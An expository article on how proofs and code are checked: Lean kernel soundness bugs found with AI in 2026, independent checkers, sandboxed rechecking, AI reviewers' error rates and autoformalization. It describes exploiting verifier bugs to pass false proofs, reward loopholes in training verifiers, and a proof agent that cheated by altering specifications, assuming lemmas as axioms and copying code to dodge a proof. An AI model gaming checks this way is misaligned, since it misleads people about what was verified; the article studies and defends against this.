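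A lot of other software runs while Lean builds a proof, including tactics, the editor, and the runtime, which manages memory for programs written in Lean. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzz testing of a verified compression program exposed a memory error in the runtime, which the program's proof did not cover. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The cause was a bug in a low-level function that cuts up text, not in the kernel. The company found the bug while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

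A reader can guard against such problems by building the project in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the computer, and then rechecking the exported proof in a fresh process. Buzzard writes on Xena that he put Anthropic's Fermat proof in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete all his files. His machine quickly ran out of memory, and he could compile the proof only after Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

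Finally, the processor or memory could make an error. A random fault is unlikely to make the checker accept a bad proof, and even less likely to do so twice, so repeating the check on a different kind of machine is a good test. It is harder to rule out a deliberate hardware attack such as Rowhammer, which exploits the physics of memory chips to change stored data.

### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, researchers found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel with Claude's help. Patrick Hulin discovered a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes for Lean's 22 July release (Lean, 2026). A dishonest author could exploit the bug only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, which was already known to be unsafe. Anyone who checked the proof with comparator was safe.

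The Collatz bug was more serious. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean disproof that contained no `sorry`. De Moura (2026) recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` on 28 July and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour and released a corrected version the same day.

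The kernel had skipped a check on part of a "nested inductive type", a complicated kind of definition. An example is a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a contradiction in Lean's logic. But this time comparator did not protect its users, as Lean (2026) acknowledged in the release notes.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found more mistakes. According to the notes for the 10 August release from Lean (2026), three were definite soundness bugs, one of which could get past comparator unless the user also ran an independent checker. The September notes from Lean (2026) describe three more soundness bugs that Selsam found, two in the kernel and one in the runtime. Together with Hulin's bug and the Collatz bug, that makes at least eight soundness bugs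 fixed in under two months. The September release also rejects older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, because bugs in them could make Lean accept false results.

The eight bugs give little reason to doubt older theorems, because they all needed deliberately constructed input that a mathematician writing an ordinary proof would almost certainly never produce. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people had found very few soundness bugs in Lean over many years, until AI became good at looking for them.

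### Why a second checker helps

An independent checker reads an exported proof and rechecks every step with its own code. The main one for Lean is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, Mario Carneiro's lean4lean, is written in Lean itself. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection where anyone can submit a checker, had 36 by December 2026. The Lean project encourages so many because, according to its slides from June, when two checkers disagree about a proof, one of them must have a bug.

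A dishonest author has to find a flaw in every checker the reader uses. Suppose each checker has a 20% chance (a made-up figure) of containing an unreported soundness bug. If the bugs are unrelated, the chance that two checkers both have one is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, and for four checkers it is 0.16%.

However, programmers may make the same mistake in every checker, because they copied code or misunderstood the same rule. If the chance of a shared bug is s, and each checker also has a separate bug with probability p, then the chance that all n checkers have a bug is

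s + (1 − s)pⁿ

With s = 2% and p = 20%, this is about 21.6% for one checker, 5.9% for two and 2.2% for four. More checkers of the same kind cannot bring it below 2%.

Lean's bugs show both unrelated and shared failures:

| Bug in Lean | What happened with nanoda |
|---|---|
| Collatz, July | A week-old version accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug of its own |
| Selsam's first group, fixed in August | It caught all of them |
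| Wrong reuse of earlier comparisons, September | It caught both false proofs that an OpenAI agent had built |
| Missing check on what counts as a proposition, September | It accepted the false proof too |
| Memory error in the runtime, September | Unaffected, since it does not use Lean's runtime |

In the Collatz case, Kumar's proof depended on two bugs at once. Jeremy Chen had already reported the one in nanoda, Bailey's checker, and it had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so readers with the latest version were safe. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. If it had, publicly reporting a bug in one checker may help a dishonest author who already knows of a bug in another, at least until everyone has updated.

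Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Carneiro had copied that part of the design, so using it as a second checker would not have helped. The missing check in September is in some ways more worrying than the Collatz bug, since a single mistake was enough to make both the official kernel and a current version of nanoda accept an invalid proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have the September bug.

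Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubts that independent checkers are worth the trouble. On 30 July, he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared storing complete proofs for later checking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't work either when the first car breaks down. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes in Selsam's first group. A researcher had gone looking for these bugs, and nobody was trying to pass off false proofs as real, but they show that a second checker can catch errors the first one misses.

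### Checking in a clean environment

A second checker is of little use if the author's code can interfere with it. Comparator, the tool that compares the proved statement with the intended one, builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and takes out only a data file of definitions, statements and proofs, with no executable code. It does all its checks on this file and never loads the author's compiled files. A dishonest author can still put a bad proof in the file, but cannot change how Lean displays or processes it.

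Since October 2026, Lean has included the command `lake check`, which rechecks a whole project in a sandbox. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a stricter mode that also runs four additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory. The command does not replace comparator, because a reader still has to confirm that the theorem is the intended one.

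Two of the new kernels come with proofs of their own. Claude wrote the first, con-leche, in Lean under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and proved that it is consistent. Everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from sets, so it can never accept a proof of `False`. The proof should rule out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz bug. Con-leche also executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking Mathlib, and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds with eight threads.

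This argument is partly circular, because the official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. But a bug in the official kernel would matter only if that proof happened to depend on the bug, or if Claude had exploited it on purpose. The proof also assumes that the set theory behind it is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency.

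Con-leche could also go wrong if Lean's compiler or runtime has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and then to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. To get past both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit faults in both Lean's and Rust's compilers or runtimes. The checkers are not otherwise independent, because con-ron is a translation of con-leche, so it is still worth running nanoda as well.

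When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians and Lean users turned to con-leche, which Breitner had just finished, to help check the proof.

### Can it withstand a dishonest author?

After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting the code that authors can run inside Lean, which de Moura considers misguided. A determined author can bypass the rest of Lean, so the kernel has to detect a bad proof on its own. He thinks the design largely worked, because a false proof needed separate bugs in two programs to be accepted. He agrees that the kernels need to be stronger, and Lean's developers are simplifying the official kernel and recruiting people to attack it.

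Paulson thinks Lean's kernel is badly designed because it does too much. The Collatz bug was in its built-in rules for recursive data types. In Isabelle and HOL Light, developers construct such types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake there cannot introduce a contradiction. Paulson admits that this work is extremely tedious. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness, and above both of them Candle, a verified version of HOL Light. His argument about kernel size is convincing, but the number of known bugs is a poor way to compare systems, because researchers with powerful AI have searched Lean very hard and probably spent far less effort on HOL Light. Kumar also had a stake in the comparison, since he helped write Candle and his company uses it.

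Max von Hippel, who works on formal methods and security, worries that models rewarded for proofs that Lean accepts will learn to exploit bugs in Lean. Lean's developers did not originally design it to resist malicious agents. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, von Hippel bets his colleague Thomas $256 that within a year, somebody will publish a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator and survives at least 48 hours of scrutiny by experienced Lean programmers. The proof may exploit a bug in Lean or prove a subtly wrong statement.

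Thomas, who reviews code for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness bugs and expects AI to exploit them, but doubts that AI will fool the experts for two days. They can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it with many tools, and a trick that gets past the kernel will often look odd in another tool. For example, if somebody writes the faulty definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary source code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. Reviewers, including Claude, could tell that Kumar's proof was a cheat.

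Breitner has so far not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. Von Hippel notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI found all of its bugs by looking for them or found some because a model cheated during training.

Thomas is probably right about proofs that would attract as much attention as a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. People are less likely to examine a false proof of a minor lemma that everyone expects to be true, especially in a project with millions of lines. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers cannot handle projects of this size. Until that improves, it will be hardest to independently recheck proofs in the largest projects, where a trick would be easiest to hide.

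## Can AI check reasoning that has not been formalized?

Most proofs, designs and programs have no formal version for a kernel to check. For example, the three papers that OpenAI withdrew over a sign error had no Lean code. An AI system can read ordinary text and report what looks wrong, as a referee or a colleague would. This takes little effort and needs no translation into a formal language, but nothing guarantees that the reports are right or complete.

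### Missed errors and false alarms

A reviewer can overlook an error, or object to something that is correct. Suppose 10 out of 100 proofs are flawed, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of the flawed proofs and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 flawed proofs | 8 | 2 |
| 90 sound proofs | 9 | 81 |

More than half of the alarms are false. The reviewer is right about 89 proofs, one fewer than if it had approved them all. It is still useful, because only 2 of the 83 proofs it passes are flawed, or about 2.4%, compared with 10% of the original 100. If 50 of the 100 proofs were flawed, the same reviewer would raise 40 true alarms and 5 false ones. It is therefore more helpful with a rough draft than with a paper that several experts have already read.

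Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, measured both error rates. Experts marked 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, and eleven models then judged the same proofs. The last column applies the results for four of these models to the example above:

| Model | Flawed proofs caught | Sound proofs flagged | Alarms per 100 proofs, if 10 are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
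| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 73.3% | 21.1% | 7 true, 19 false |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 21.9% | 7 true, 20 false |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.0% | 6.0% | 5 true, 5 false |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 3.6% | 4 true, 3 false |

The models would probably do better on ordinary proofs, because the researchers chose ones on which an AI verifier kept changing its verdict. Newer models may also do better. In 94 of its 95 false alarms, GPT-5.5 was too strict, for example rejecting a proof for omitting a step that mathematicians normally leave out. An author might welcome some of those comments. More worryingly, GPT-5.5 often rejected a flawed proof for the wrong reason. It caught 73.3% of the flawed proofs, but only 55.1% when it also had to explain the error correctly.

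One can run a reviewer several times and accept a proof only if every run accepts it. Kong and colleagues did this with a verifier they had trained. A single run accepted 81.4% of sound proofs, and eight runs unanimously accepted 79.4%. Had the runs been independent, all eight would have accepted only about 19% (0.814⁸). The share of flawed proofs caught rose from 77% to 85%, whereas independent runs would have caught nearly all of them. The runs evidently make mostly the same mistakes, which limits both how many sound proofs are lost and how many more flawed ones are caught by repeating them.

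Checking each step separately may help more. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a system that did this caught all 10 flawed proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones. The test was small, and a system that catches only three quarters of flawed proofs would still catch all 10 about 6% of the time. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that uses Lean internally to check proofs written in ordinary language. It rarely passed a wrong or incomplete proof, but it marked 11 of 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another 4 as incomplete.

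AI graders are better at comparing groups of proofs than at judging a single one. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions to olympiad-level problems with marks from human experts. The best model chose the correct grade out of four only 54% of the time. Yet when another AI grader scored 14 models on 30 hard problems each, the models' average scores had a correlation of 0.93 with their averages from human graders. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, but an author with one proof has nothing to average. This grader also had reference solutions and marking guidelines, which such an author lacks.

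### Models that check their own proofs

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to find errors in its own informal proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain the method in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. Experts scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The developers then trained a verifier to predict these scores, with the reward

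1 − |s′ − s|

where s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's. This had a loophole. A verifier that gave a bad proof 0 received the full reward even if it had invented the errors it listed. The developers therefore trained another model to judge whether the reported errors were real, and multiplied the reward by that model's score. The average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the model that helped train the verifier also did the marking.

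When the same model wrote a proof and assessed it, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. The developers responded by basing 76% of the model's reward on the proof and 24% on an accurate self-assessment. Suppose a proof deserves a score of 0.5 out of 1. If the model gives it 0.5 and explains the problem well, the reward is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.62. If the model gives it 1, the reward is at most 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.50.

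On the hardest problems, the system revised its proofs until one passed 64 separate checks, for up to 16 rounds. Human experts gave its proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human scored 90. For every problem the system fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 checks. Self-checking can therefore work very well on competition problems, which have short proofs and need little specialist literature.

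Models can also agree too readily with the user. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) altered competition problems to produce 501 false but plausible theorems and asked models to prove them. GPT-5 accepted 28.5% of them and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 33.1%. On the problems that called for a proof, GPT-5 accepted the false statement 20.8% of the time if it could solve the original problem and 47.2% of the time if it could not, so it was least reliable where a user would most need help. But even a small model, Qwen3-4B, could disprove most of the false statements when asked to. Asking a model to look for a counterexample is therefore safer than asking it to confirm a claim.

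The best models have since improved a lot. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a harder test built from claims that recent research papers had refuted. In 168 responses to the August edition, GPT-6 Astra never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 responses and said in the other 91 that it could not find a proof. Other models still claim to have proved false statements. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, while a model that always gave up would score 66.7%.

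A model that is honest about its own proofs may still be poor at finding errors in other people's. Kong and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning errors when writing proofs but overlooked many when reviewing them.

### Feedback for authors

In November 2025, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, offered authors an AI review of their papers before submission. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the experiment. One author wrote that Google's tool had found an "embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which made the whole proof incorrect.

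*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) reports survey responses from 124 STOC authors. 92.7% found the tool's feedback very or mostly helpful, but only 55.8% thought it was mostly or entirely factual. Authors can tolerate false alarms because they know their own papers and can often dismiss a bad comment quickly. An editor deciding whether to publish the paper would find bad comments much harder to dismiss.

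In the same survey, 11.6% of authors said the tool had found errors in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. When ICML, a machine-learning conference, offered a later version, 35.4% of 733 respondents said the same. ICML reports that the program covered about 4,500 papers and that feedback took about half an hour. Authors who had a good experience may have been more likely to answer the surveys, and the results can't include errors that both the authors and the tool missed.

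Jayaram and colleagues tested a newer version of the tool on 26 papers with 29 known errors in equations or proofs, to estimate how many errors it misses. The tool found 26 of the errors, while a single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16. They conclude that nearly all of the papers' authors would have caught their mistakes with the tool. This slightly overstates the result, because the authors would also have had to recognise the correct report among any false ones, which the test did not count.

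Jayaram and colleagues explain how quickly false reports can add up. If each run of a model lists 10 possible problems and has a 10% chance of including a critical error, a user has to read about 100 listed problems over ten runs to find one such error. Their tool tries to avoid this by dividing the paper being checked into parts, spending the most computing time on the hardest ones, and removing duplicates and invented references from the final report.

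False alarms are also hard to count in real papers. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses papers whose authors later corrected a mistake, and counts any other reported error as a false alarm. Some of those errors may be real mistakes that nobody has noticed, so the actual false-alarm rate may be lower.

Human review is not a very high standard for AI to beat. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw deliberately inserted into a paper.

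### Reviewing and testing code

OpenAI uses an AI reviewer on every code change in its internal repositories. Trębacz (2025), in the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argues that a comment is worth making only if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost. In symbols, the reviewer should comment if

p × D > V + (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that the comment is right, D is the damage it would prevent, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the cost of acting on it if it is wrong. Suppose V is $50 and F is $100. A bug that would cost $2,000 is worth reporting if the reviewer is at least about 7% sure of it. For a bug that would cost $100, the threshold is 75%.

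Developers have little patience for false alarms, so OpenAI trained its reviewer to raise few of them, even though it misses more bugs as a result. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments are positive. ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025) reports that authors change their code after 52.7% of comments. Neither number measures how many bugs the reviewer misses. It is also hard to judge whether a comment is right. Trębacz several times thought a comment on her own code was wrong, then discovered after an hour's work that it was right.

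She also worries that developers will treat the reviewer's approval as a guarantee. The same model also writes much of the code it reviews, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that engineers marked less than 1% of its AI reviewer's findings as incorrect. The true error rate may be higher if they ignored some incorrect findings instead of marking them.

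A test can provide stronger evidence than a comment because it produces an input on which the program misbehaves. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, built an agent that reads a function's name, documentation and code, and infers a property that should always hold. It then writes a test that tries many generated inputs. One function was supposed to divide a dictionary (a table of named values) into smaller pieces, and the agent inferred that putting the pieces back together should give the original. A simplified version of such a test is:

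```
@given(st.dictionaries(st.text(), st.integers()),
       st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=10))
def test_pieces(original, size):
    rebuilt = {}
    for piece in slice_dictionary(original, size):
        rebuilt.update(piece)
    assert rebuilt == original
```

A bug made the function return the first piece repeatedly. When a dictionary of five entries is split into pieces of two, the rebuilt dictionary has only two entries, so the test fails. The test passes when the dictionary has two entries or fewer, because the first piece is then the whole dictionary, so a programmer who tried only tiny examples would miss the bug.

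The agent produced 984 bug reports on more than 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 and found that 56% described real bugs, but only 32% described bugs worth reporting to the developers. After an AI model ranked all the reports, 86% of the top-scoring ones were valid. One real bug was in NumPy, a widely used package for numerical work, which sometimes returned negative numbers when sampling from a distribution that has only positive ones.

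The agent can still infer the wrong property, just as a formal specification can state the wrong requirement. It correctly reported that a function for the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the developers replied that this was intended, because the function can use the older Julian calendar.

### Category Labs' comparison

Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, compared ordinary AI review with work based on formal specifications. Monad checks an account balance that is a few blocks old when it decides whether to accept a transaction. If the account can't pay the fee by the time the transaction runs, the chain can stop. The designers therefore required accounts to keep a reserve for fees, with some exceptions.

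The program that enforced this rule had a bug. It used a provisional balance without recording that its result depended on that balance, and one computer on a test network crashed as a result. In June 2026, Category Labs tried to get Claude Opus 4.8 to find the bug:

| What Claude received | Result |
|---|---|
| The code and the design document | It missed the bug and reported another that was not real |
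| A formal specification, with a request for a proof sketch | It missed the bug and gave an invalid proof |
| A further request, in the same chat, for a counterexample | It found the bug |

The formal specification helped, but Claude found the bug without completing a proof. The request for a counterexample mattered a lot, as it did with the false theorems in BrokenMath.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 missed an older design bug in an ordinary review but found it while attempting a proof in Rocq. GPT-5.4 found the bug by review alone that month, and so did Claude Opus 4.8 in June. Category Labs acknowledges that the newer models might have seen its earlier work in their training data, and that its sample is too small for definite conclusions.

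A single case can show that a strong model's review may miss a real bug that a precise specification helps to expose, but not how often this happens. The choice of bugs also favours formal methods, because Category Labs had found several of them through its own proofs. In one trial, Claude's ordinary review missed the known bug but found a different one in a function that nobody had tried to verify. A fairer comparison would use many bugs from different sources, give each method the same computing time, and count false alarms.

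### Deciding what to prove

Review, testing and proof have different strengths:

| | AI review | Property-based testing | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About 20 minutes and $15–25 for a code change | Computing time, plus about an hour for an expert to check a serious report | Often days of AI work, plus writing the specification |
| What it can cover | Any text, including whether the requirements make sense | Code that runs, on the inputs tried | Every case in the formal statement |
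| What a pass means | The reviewer noticed nothing wrong | No tested input broke the property | The statement is true if the trusted base is sound |
| What a failure means | There may be an error | An input breaks the property, though the property may be wrong | The claim may be false, or just hard to prove |

The review figures are for Anthropic's tool, and the price comes from InfoQ (2026). Proofs vary much more in the time and money they take. Category Labs spent four person-weeks proving by hand that a model of its reserve rule was correct, and thinks AI could now cut this to less than one person-week. Dekoninck and colleagues note that AI systems for formal proof can cost over $50 per problem.

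It therefore makes sense to start with the methods that take less work. Category Labs writes a formal specification, asks an AI for counterexamples, fixes the design and asks again. It attempts a proof only when the AI finds no more counterexamples. Without this search, its agents have sometimes spent days trying to prove something false.

Comparing two reviews can also give a rough estimate of how many bugs remain. Biologists use the same method to count frogs in a pond. If one review finds 20 bugs, another finds 15, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5 = 60. The reviews found 30 different bugs, so about 30 are left. This assumes that the reviews are independent. Two runs of the same model will tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes the estimate too low.

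A mathematician could use review to choose which parts of a paper to formalize. Suppose a paper has 40 lemmas, 4 of them flawed, and the reviewer from the first example checks all 40. It will flag about 3 of the flawed lemmas and 4 of the sound ones. If the lemmas are equally hard to formalize, trying to formalize only those 7 takes about a sixth of the work of trying all 40. The reviewer will still miss about one flawed lemma, so the mathematician should also formalize the lemmas on which the main theorem depends most, even if the reviewer did not flag them.

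## What still stops people from using these tools every day?

By late 2026, mathematicians could have a whole paper checked in Lean without writing any Lean themselves, and some did so routinely. Programmers have gained less so far. AI writes their proofs too, but programs change far more often than finished papers.

| | Mathematician with a paper | Engineer with a program |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the proof | AI does nearly all of it | AI does most of it, but may use up a week's subscription allowance in two days |
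| Stating the claim | The paper already states it in prose | Somebody has to write a specification, often from nothing |
| Reading | The main statements and the definitions behind them | The specification, and often the code as well |
| Later changes | A new version of Lean or its library can break the proof | Any change to the code can break it too |

### Checking your own papers

In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes learning, with little programming experience, to check whether a Lean statement matches a theorem. Taylor took a Lean course in autumn 2025 and was "likely the *worst* student in the class", but about ten hours of lessons were enough. In February 2026, a colleague, Jaume de Dios Pont, suggested having language models formalize their joint papers, and within a month they had two papers in Lean. More than a dozen mathematicians in their field have since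 checked papers of their own.

To formalize a paper, its author installs Lean and a coding agent, gives the agent the paper, and lets it write and repair code until Lean accepts the result. In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor provide prompts for any paper under 150 pages that needs no background beyond Mathlib. They first had to design special workflows for the agents, but by November they considered this largely unnecessary.

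The author can skip the proof but has to read the statements. One of the guide's examples is the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for nonnegative real numbers a and b. If an agent declared a and b as natural numbers instead, the theorem would still be true and Lean would accept a proof, but the theorem would no longer cover a = 0.5. To practise spotting such mistakes, Taylor's group asked a model for two Lean versions of a theorem, one with a subtle error, and tried to pick the correct one.

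In *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026), Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at Sorbonne University, recommends a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, and ideally to both. Agents formalized a 145-page paper of his in about 36 hours, producing about 270,000 lines of code. A human expert working at the rate assumed earlier, 30 hours a page, would have needed more than 4,000 hours.

In Armstrong's projects, one strong model plans the work and directs up to twelve other agents. It has the most important statements written first, then "frozen" so that no agent can change them to make a proof easier. A cheap model writes most of the Lean and gets about 80% of it right, and stronger ones fix the rest. Armstrong lists only projects that worked, and he had formalized a large theory by April, so a beginner will probably need longer.

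Taylor also uses Lean before a paper is finished. A long paper on differential equations may have five or six nearly independent parts that must fit together at the end. Once Lean has checked one part, the authors can take more risks with the others.

If the agent finds a gap in a proof, someone has to decide whether to add an assumption, weaken the conclusion or find a better argument, and each choice leads to a different paper. *PaperFormalizer* (Blanchet, 2026) presents a system that leaves this choice to the author. It runs inside Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, asks the author about any ambiguous statement, and proposes each repair in ordinary mathematical notation.

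Missing definitions are still an obstacle. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) tested leading models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources. Success depended less on the branch of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas missing from the library. Even when a model can build them, a paper's author has to read the new definitions, so a paper in a field that Mathlib barely covers takes much more checking. To address this, Taylor's colleague David Muñoz-Lahoz started a shared library for their field, Banach lattices, which contained the core theory within two months.

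### What people delegated in 2025

People delegated much less before coding agents became popular. In summer 2025, Collins, Frieder and colleagues gave seven people six problems with written proofs to formalize in Lean (*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, 2026). The participants could use any AI tools on three problems, but only a text editor and Lean on the other three.

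Access to AI raised the chance of a correct formalization by about 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 50. It had no clear effect on time, since the data are compatible with AI saving 44 minutes per problem or adding 57. There was one problem that nobody solved, with or without AI.

Five participants did most of the formalization themselves and used AI to complete lines of code or find lemmas. One of them said that, when working without tools, they mainly missed being able to search the library for theorems. A sixth, with limited experience in Lean and mathematics, left nearly everything to AI and solved only one problem. The seventh combined several tools, for example using one to suggest lemmas, another to write routine code and a third to rewrite code in a different style.

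That autumn, Collins and colleagues also surveyed people with some formalization experience. Of the 27 who answered a question about how they wanted to work, 18 wanted to keep high-level control and 4 never wanted to use AI. Respondents complained most that the tools were unreliable.

Seven participants are too few for a precise estimate, and the tools they used are now out of date. Leaving the whole proof to AI worked badly for the one person who tried it in 2025, but it worked well for Armstrong a year later. Armstrong's method still lets people choose the theorem and inspect the frozen statements, which gives them the high-level control that most respondents wanted.

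### A programmer who wrote only specifications

Kleppmann imagined programmers who write specifications and never read the code. In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), Arnaud Spiwack, who has a doctorate in formal proof and wrote for the software company Tweag, tried something close to this. He had AI write nearly all of a small program in Rocq and all of its proofs. The program was a SAT solver, which looks for values that make a logical formula true. For "A or B, and not A", it should answer that A is false and B is true.

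Spiwack was impressed by how the agent handled proofs. When a proof needed a lemma that belonged in another file, the agent added it there, whereas older automation would have reported an error. After a change to the program, it repaired the affected proofs. When it concluded a claim was false, it produced counterexamples and explained them well.

The work went considerably faster than writing the program and its proofs by hand, but Spiwack thinks writing the program without proofs would have been faster still. He forgot parts of the most important invariant, which took about 50 lines, and the agent then spent a long time trying to prove claims that needed correcting. He also had to read the code carefully, because the specification did not cover how the program did its job, and the agent tended to write slow code.

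The agent also cheated by altering the specification, assuming lemmas as axioms instead of proving them, and once copying the whole program to avoid proving that a revised version was correct. Listing the axioms would expose the assumed lemmas, and freezing the statements would prevent changes to the specification. Spiwack recommends keeping the statements that matter apart from the long proofs, so that a reviewer notices when a statement changes.

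Spiwack usually used up his weekly allowance of tokens in under two days, and once by the middle of the first afternoon. He guesses that the proofs cost about 100 times as much to generate as the program. When he tried a cheaper model, the results were "disastrous". Armstrong uses a cheaper model for most of his Lean code, possibly with better results because his agents start from a written proof and have stronger models to correct them. Spiwack's agents had to work out why the program was correct.

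This was one small experiment, and Spiwack acknowledges that his company sells programming expertise. But a SAT solver has an unusually clear specification, so the experiment would probably have gone worse with many ordinary programs. He is more optimistic about using agents to maintain programs that already have proofs.

### When a small change breaks a proof

Suppose a shop charges $5 per item, and a programmer has proved that buying more never costs less:

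```
def price (n : Nat) : Nat := 5 * n

theorem never_cheaper (a b : Nat) (h : a ≤ b) :
    price a ≤ price b :=
  Nat.mul_le_mul_left 5 h
```

The proof cites a library theorem that multiplying both sides of an inequality by the same natural number preserves it. The shop then adds a $2 delivery charge, so the programmer changes the first line to `5 * n + 2`. The claim is still true, but Lean rejects the proof because the proof only shows that 5a ≤ 5b, and the claim is now 5a + 2 ≤ 5b + 2. An agent can repair this in seconds by citing one more theorem.

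Next, the shop lowers the price to $4 per item for orders of ten or more. Nine items cost $47 and ten cost $42, so the theorem is now false and nobody can repair the proof. Somebody has to decide whether the discount is a mistake or the shop no longer cares about the rule. An agent told only to get the code to compile might add the assumption that b is less than 10. Lean would accept the new theorem even though ten items would still cost less than nine.

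AI has made the first kind of repair much easier. The second still needs a decision from someone who knows what the program is for, and a busy team may face such decisions every week.

A finished proof can also break when nobody has changed it. *Lean Refactor* (2026) describes how Lean and Mathlib's weekly releases often rename theorems and break the projects that use them. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) reports how often this happens in an archive of 211 formalization projects that AI agents maintain. One upgrade in 2026 stopped 44 of the 59 projects then in the archive from compiling, and the latest one broke 97 of 191. Two smaller updates in between broke only 19 of 145 and 3 of 148. Agents made the initial repairs, but the latest upgrade needed further work. AI wrote all but one page of *Lean Pool*, but these counts come from compiler results.

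A project can instead stay on an old version, but then it misses any corrections. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) points out that upgrading can also change what a theorem means without causing an error. If the library changes a definition that the theorem's statement uses, the code can still compile, but the statement no longer means what it did when a person carefully reviewed it. After an upgrade, people may therefore need to review statements again as well as repair proofs.

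### Ready-made instructions for coding agents

A skill is a set of written instructions that a coding agent reads before a particular kind of task. Armstrong has published his skills, which explain how to organize a large Lean project, so other mathematicians can start by asking an agent to install them.

Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, wrote a skill for Verus, the verifier for Rust programs. They wanted to reduce the number of `assume` statements, which tell Verus to accept something without proof. A tiny example is:

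```
fn next(x: u32) -> (y: u32)
    ensures y > x
{
    assume(x < 100);
    x + 1
}
```

The largest `u32` value is 4,294,967,295, and adding 1 to it overflows. The `assume` line tells Verus that x is below 100, so Verus accepts the function even though nothing prevents a caller from passing the largest value. If the programmer made x < 100 a precondition instead, Verus would require every verified caller to prove it.

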